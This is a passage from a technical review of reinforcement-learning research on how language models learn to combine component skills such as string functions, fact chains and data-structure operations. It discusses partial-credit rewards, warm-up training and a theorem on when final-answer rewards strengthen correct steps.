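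Partial credit can also discourage a useful change. Suppose that most attempts pass 16 of 20 tests with a crude method, and one attempt uses a better method but contains a mistake and passes only 10. GRPO gives that attempt a negative advantage, so training makes the better method less likely. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all these attempts earn zero, so training does not discourage the better method. This may be why switching rewards worked for the sequence puzzles when partial credit alone did not. In Avida, too, one population reached EQU through a mutation that destroyed a simpler, rewarded function.

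Jiang and colleagues' results point to the same danger. Their model scored lower when it got credit for every correct subproblem (41.9) than when it got credit only for the last answer (43.9). They suggest that the model may have earned rewards for later answers that didn't build on the earlier ones, but show no examples. Stopping credit at the first mistake prevents this, but a badly written subproblem then blocks all credit after it.

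Terzolo and colleagues avoid the danger more completely, because their grades can only divide a reward that the attempt has already earned. For the same reason, the grades can't help when every attempt at a task earns zero. Partial credit can start learning on such a task only if it rewards attempts that fail the full task, and a model can collect those rewards without making progress.

To test whether partial credit measures progress, researchers could switch to the all-or-nothing reward at different points in the warm-up. As in Ferguson and Lalejini's replay experiments, they would restart from each checkpoint several times, but record how long the model takes to solve the full task reliably. If models restarted from checkpoints with more partial credit take less time, the partial score is a useful measure of progress. If the score keeps rising while the remaining time stays the same, the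 model is probably only getting better at passing the easy tests.

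## Whether learning the parts is enough to combine them

Splitting a hard problem into parts helps only if a model can put the parts together. Several research groups test this with string functions. Suppose *f* puts a hyphen between neighbouring characters and *g* moves the first character to the end. Then *g*(kqz) is qzk, and *f*(*g*(kqz)) is q-z-k. In the other order, *f*(kqz) is k-q-z, and *g*(*f*(kqz)) is -q-zk. A model that can apply *f* and *g* separately may still get *f*(*g*(kqz)) wrong, because it also has to apply *g* first and then apply *f* to the result.

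As in the ten-step task, a model can fail on the pair just because it sometimes fails on *f* or *g* alone. It has trouble combining the skills only if its score on the pair is well below the product of its scores on *f* and *g*.

### Knowing every step but failing the chain

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, measured both scores. They trained a small Transformer with 14 million parameters on 21 string functions, using 200,000 examples of single functions and 200,000 of two-function chains. The functions had meaningless names such as func_20, so the model had to learn what each one did. It then had to solve longer chains, writing out each intermediate string. One chain of five functions sorts the letters of *bnqi*, moves each letter three places along the alphabet, repeats that shift, capitalises every second letter and moves the last letter to the front.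 The correct strings after each step are *binq*, *elqt*, *hotw*, *hOtW* and *WhOt*.

When a program gave the model one function at a time and fed each answer back in, the model solved 85.4% of four-function chains, about what we would expect if each step independently succeeded 96% of the time. When the model got the whole chain at once, it solved 0.2%. With five functions, the figures were 77.3% and zero. The model could carry out nearly all the individual steps and had practised every possible pair of functions, but it almost never solved these longer chains unaided.

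Such a failure can have a superficial cause. In another experiment, Shin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 119 individual text-processing commands, then asked it for pipelines in which each command passes its output to the next. The model answered about 70% of these requests with just one command. After one round of training on two-command pipelines, it wrote the right number of commands for most pipeline lengths. A model trained only on single steps may have learned to stop after one.

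### Rewarding correct answers to combined problems

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a language model individual string functions by ordinary next-token training, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of functions. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions, even though the reinforcement learning had used chains of at most two. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's components. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues also report that when reinforcement learning used only single functions, the model became very good at them but didn't learn to combine them.

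Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied a different combination, in which a model must use facts from memory together with facts from a text. They wrote biographies of thousands of invented people. In one question, the model must name the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor. The prompt supplies some of the needed facts, such as who the editor is, and the model must recall the rest from biographies it saw in training.

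A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was taught the two component skills by supervised training, in which it imitated worked answers to about 88,000 questions that needed only memory and 2,700 that needed only the text. For comparison, another copy was trained on about 181,000 composite questions. The table gives the percentage of composite questions each model then answered correctly.

| Supervised training on | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a new relation |
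|---|---|---|---|
| The two components | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Composite questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

Supervised training on composites worked far better on familiar material but slightly worse on new relations, meaning relations such as "advisor" that had never appeared in a training question. The size of the drop on new relations is uncertain, because an appendix table lists 7.8 instead of 18.4 for what seems to be the same test.

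Cheng and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 12,800 composite questions, rewarding only the final answer. The model that had learned both components nearly doubled its score at all three levels. Models that had learned only one component did not generalise much, which is unsurprising because every composite question needs both. It is more informative that models with a similar starting score, reached through supervised training on 10% or 20% of the composites, gained almost nothing. These models had seen fewer examples in total, but starting with the components also worked better when Cheng and colleagues matched the number of examples.

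They also checked for new abilities by allowing many attempts per question. The model with both components stayed clearly better than it had been before reinforcement learning, even at 512 attempts. The model trained on composites had lost almost all of its advantage by 32 attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model that had learned simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

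In the biography experiment, however, the component questions, which relied on either memory or the text alone, already required the model to link two to five facts. The model had therefore practised linking facts, and reinforcement learning only had to teach it to switch between the two sources. It could also already answer a quarter to a third of the composite questions, so it had many correct answers to learn from.

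### Training only on the parts

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning on single operations with reinforcement learning on series of operations. The tasks involve data structures, which are ways of organising data in a program. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A series might continue by deleting the item at position 0, giving [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

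They trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which follows instructions but has had little training in reasoning. The results depended on how the operations fitted together:

- **Repeated insertions:** Training on single insertions brought only marginal gains on series of insertions.
- **Insertions mixed with deletions:** Training on single operations brought little or no gain on mixed series. The same was true of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.
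- **Branching tasks:** Building a segment tree requires results from separate branches. All the models could do nearly all the single steps, but the model trained on single steps quickly fell to almost zero on the whole task as problems grew.

Training on series of operations improved scores on series in all three cases. It also maintained or improved scores on single operations. But branching tasks were still hard at longer lengths.

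The models were trained for the same number of steps, but each series contains several operations, so the model trained on series had more practice at each operation. This could explain part of the difference for lists, but it can hardly explain the difference for segment trees, where performance on single operations was already close to perfect.

He and colleagues explain the failure to transfer with a bound on the error:

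P(failure on the whole task) ≤ *C* × *ε*.

Here *ε* is the error rate on single operations. *C* measures how much more often the whole task leads to particular situations than single-operation training does, added up over all the steps, and is at least the number of steps. Suppose deleting from a nearly empty list makes up 1% of the single-operation problems, and a model always fails at it. The model can still score 99% on those problems, but if every series passes through that situation once, it fails every series. *C* is then 100 and *ε* is 0.01, so the bound is 1 and gives no guarantee.

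Transfer from a series of operations to its parts is easier to guarantee than the reverse. If the model can't repair a mistake in the first operation, every such mistake makes the whole series wrong, so the error rate on first operations can't exceed the error rate on series. The finding that training on series preserves the parts follows partly from this limit, so it is less informative than the finding that training on the parts fails to improve performance on series.

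He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test on requests that need several software tools. The test shows that practice with single calls doesn't teach a model to make several. It gives little evidence about passing results from one call to the next, because the calls were parallel and didn't need each other's results.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports similar results for mathematics. After reinforcement learning on isolated skills, models often scored above 69% on those skills, but in almost all cases models that had mastered two skills separately failed when a problem needed both.

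### Do the results conflict?

The experimental results in these papers are mostly consistent, although the titles and summaries seem to disagree. One describes component skills as a prerequisite, while another reports that training on them doesn't transfer.

| Study | Starting skill | After training on parts only | After rewarding composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (string functions) | Individual functions, taught first | Good at single functions, didn't combine them | Solved new combinations and longer chains |
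| Cheng and colleagues (memory and text) | Chains of facts from one source, taught first | 24% to 35% on composites | Scores nearly doubled |
| He and colleagues (data structures) | Whatever general training had provided | Little or no gain on mixed operations | Clear gains, with single operations kept or improved |

In all three studies, training on the parts left a large gap that reinforcement learning on composites reduced. He and colleagues did not test Cheng and colleagues' recommendation to teach the parts first and then reward composites. The models in the study by He and colleagues had probably learned much of what they needed about lists and trees from general training.

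*Select and Improve* (2026) uses problems that link several calculations in a finite field, a number system in which arithmetic wraps round. A model that had learned to combine two calculations from worked examples improved substantially when reinforcement learning moved on to problems with three to five. A model that knew the individual calculations but had seen no combinations did not improve at all. The paper says this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, and suggests that some combined examples are essential.

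The results may differ because reinforcement learning started on problems of different lengths. A problem with three to five parts, each of one or two steps, is much longer than a pair of string functions. If the model never solved such a problem, it had no success to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning would also fail on two-part problems. Starting with two-part problems would be a good test, since models that can combine two parts can extend that skill to longer chains. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems instead of ordinary ones raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%.

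### A short warm-up on composites

Shin and colleagues tested whether a few combined examples can get reinforcement learning started. They had the model solve 512 training problems one step at a time, joined its answers into full solutions, and trained the model on them for 24 updates. They did not correct these solutions, and about 12% of those for four-function strings and 23% of those for five-function strings were wrong. After this warm-up, reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers.

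The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. Reinforcement learning without the warm-up generated twice as many tokens.

| Task | Before | After warm-up | After warm-up and reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four string functions | 0.2 | 38.7 | 50.1 | under 3 |
| Four functions that preserve length | 0.0 | 47.5 | 61.7 | under 3 |
| Five string functions | 0.0 | 11.5 | 19.2 | 0 |
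| Three Python functions | 3.3 | 22.1 | 55.6 | 54.3 |

On strings, the warm-up accounted for most of the gain with four functions and more than half with five. On Python programs, it barely changed the final scores and mainly halved the number of tokens needed. The Python model could already solve 3.3% of the problems, whereas the string model solved almost none. This suggests that combined examples are necessary only when the model would otherwise almost never succeed, which would also reconcile the results of *Select and Improve* with those of Yuan and colleagues.

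The warm-up also gives the model information that reinforcement learning alone doesn't provide, because someone has to split each problem correctly before the model can solve it in steps. The string model went straight from chains of two functions to four or five, and moving to three first might have made worked solutions unnecessary.

The two stages recovered only part of the accuracy lost when the model had to combine the steps. Afterwards, it solved 50.1% of four-function chains, compared with 85.4% before the warm-up, when the program fed it one function at a time.

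### Combinations the model has never seen

A model that solves composite tasks may have memorised specific combinations of parts. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, tested for this by keeping some combinations out of training. They used 24 string functions and 10 ways of routing results between them, such as passing on only the first result or joining the first two.

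Reinforcement learning on single functions helped a model combine them, but much less than reinforcement learning on chains of functions did. The model first received supervised training on chains of three functions, then 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three. On unseen chains of four, it scored 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after reinforcement learning on single functions and 42.6% after reinforcement learning on chains of three.

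In another experiment, supervised training brought a model's accuracy to 83% on the three-function chains used in training but only 22% on new ones. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 98% and 55%. A researcher who tested only the familiar chains would have concluded that the model could already combine the functions well after supervised training alone.

The ability to combine skills seems to be only partly general. When Kong and colleagues left 8 of the 24 functions out of reinforcement learning, the model did worse on chains that contained them. Adding those functions back on their own didn't help much with longer chains, but adding chains that contained them recovered much of the lost performance. Shin and colleagues found a similar limit with text-processing commands. Their trained model solved 88% of pipelines made from commands it had practised combining, 73% of those with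 one command it had practised only alone, and 46% of those made entirely from commands it had practised only alone. Even 46% was far more than it could solve before any training on pipelines, so some of the skill transferred.

How hard a combination of skills is to learn depends on how the skills are arranged as well as which ones it contains, so counting them doesn't fully capture the difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) before deeply nested ones. At the same depth, they had more trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)).

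Kong and colleagues also found that supervised training on chains generalised better than supervised training on single functions, even on tests of single functions. Cheng and colleagues got better results by starting with components, but the components in the biography experiment were themselves chains of facts, so they resemble Kong and colleagues' composites more than the single functions. Both results are consistent with the idea that a model should be trained on some form of chaining before reinforcement learning, and then be given new combinations.

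### When a reward for the final answer favours the right step

Reinforcement learning on composite tasks rewards only the final answer, so it may strengthen wrong intermediate steps that happen to lead to right answers. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) worked out when it strengthens the correct steps. In their simplified model, the network already has a fixed set of skills, each of which produces one token. Training changes only how likely the network is to choose each skill at each step.

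For a given skill at a given step, they define the task-advantage ratio

*ρ* = P(correct final answer | the network chooses this skill here) / P(correct final answer | it chooses another skill here).

They proved that the average change in the network's preference for the skill is

*ηγ*² × P(chosen | correct) × (1 − P(chosen)) × (1 − 1/*ρ*),

where *η* is the learning rate and *γ* is a constant. P(chosen | correct) is how often successful attempts use the skill at that step. The first three factors are never negative, so the last one determines the direction. If *ρ* is above 1, training makes the skill more likely, and if it is below 1, less likely. Whether the skill belongs to the correct method has no direct effect.

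A correct step can be less likely than a wrong one to lead to the right answer, depending on how the network behaves at the other steps. Suppose a problem takes two steps, each with a choice between skills A and B. Using A twice always gives the right answer, using B twice gives the right answer for half of the problems, and using one of each never does. If the network chooses A with probability *p* at each step, then choosing A first succeeds with probability *p*, and choosing B first succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/2. The ratio of these probabilities is 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which is above 1 only if *p* is above one third.

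| Starting probability of A | Success after choosing A first | Success after choosing B first | *ρ* | Eventual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 100% |

Both networks have both skills and could combine them correctly, but training drives the first to use B every time, which leaves it stuck at 50%. Starting skill can therefore determine whether a model learns the right combination, as well as how quickly.

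Barzilai and colleagues also proved that training finds the correct combination if the right skill at every step keeps a ratio of at least 1 + *α* and every wrong skill stays below 1. If *S* is the number of steps and *m* is the smaller of the permitted error and the lowest starting probability of a correct choice, the number of updates needed is proportional to

(1 + 1/*α*) *S*² log(*S*/*m*) / *m*².

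Doubling the number of steps therefore requires roughly four times as many updates, if nothing else changes. If a correct choice starts out ten times less likely, training can require a hundred times as many updates.

Parity functions are again a bad case, because a nearly correct set of bits does no better than guessing. If the network reads *d* bits one at a time and starts by deciding at random whether to include each in the product, *α* is 1/2^(*d* − 1), which is about 0.002 for ten bits, and the number of updates needed grows exponentially. If each wrong step instead multiplies the chance of success by some *λ*, *α* is at least (1 − *λ*)/*λ* for the largest *λ*. With *λ* = 0.5, the correct step doubles the chance of success however long the chain is. With *λ* = 0.9, *α* may be only 0.11, so a model that recovers easily from mistakes gets a weaker training signal for avoiding them.

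String functions should have a very favourable ratio, since applying the wrong function nearly always gives the wrong final string. Yet reinforcement learning alone failed on Shin and colleagues' longer chains. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that training keeps drawing attempts at each problem until one succeeds, and counts only the updates, not the attempts. If each of five steps has a 10% chance of being right, and only a fully correct chain succeeds, one success takes about 100,000 attempts on average.

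Kong and colleagues state this second requirement explicitly. In their analysis, a useful step appears more often in rewarded attempts than in attempts overall if success is more likely with the step than without it and the model already takes the step some of the time. Shin and colleagues' warm-up addressed the second condition by making complete chains common enough to be rewarded.
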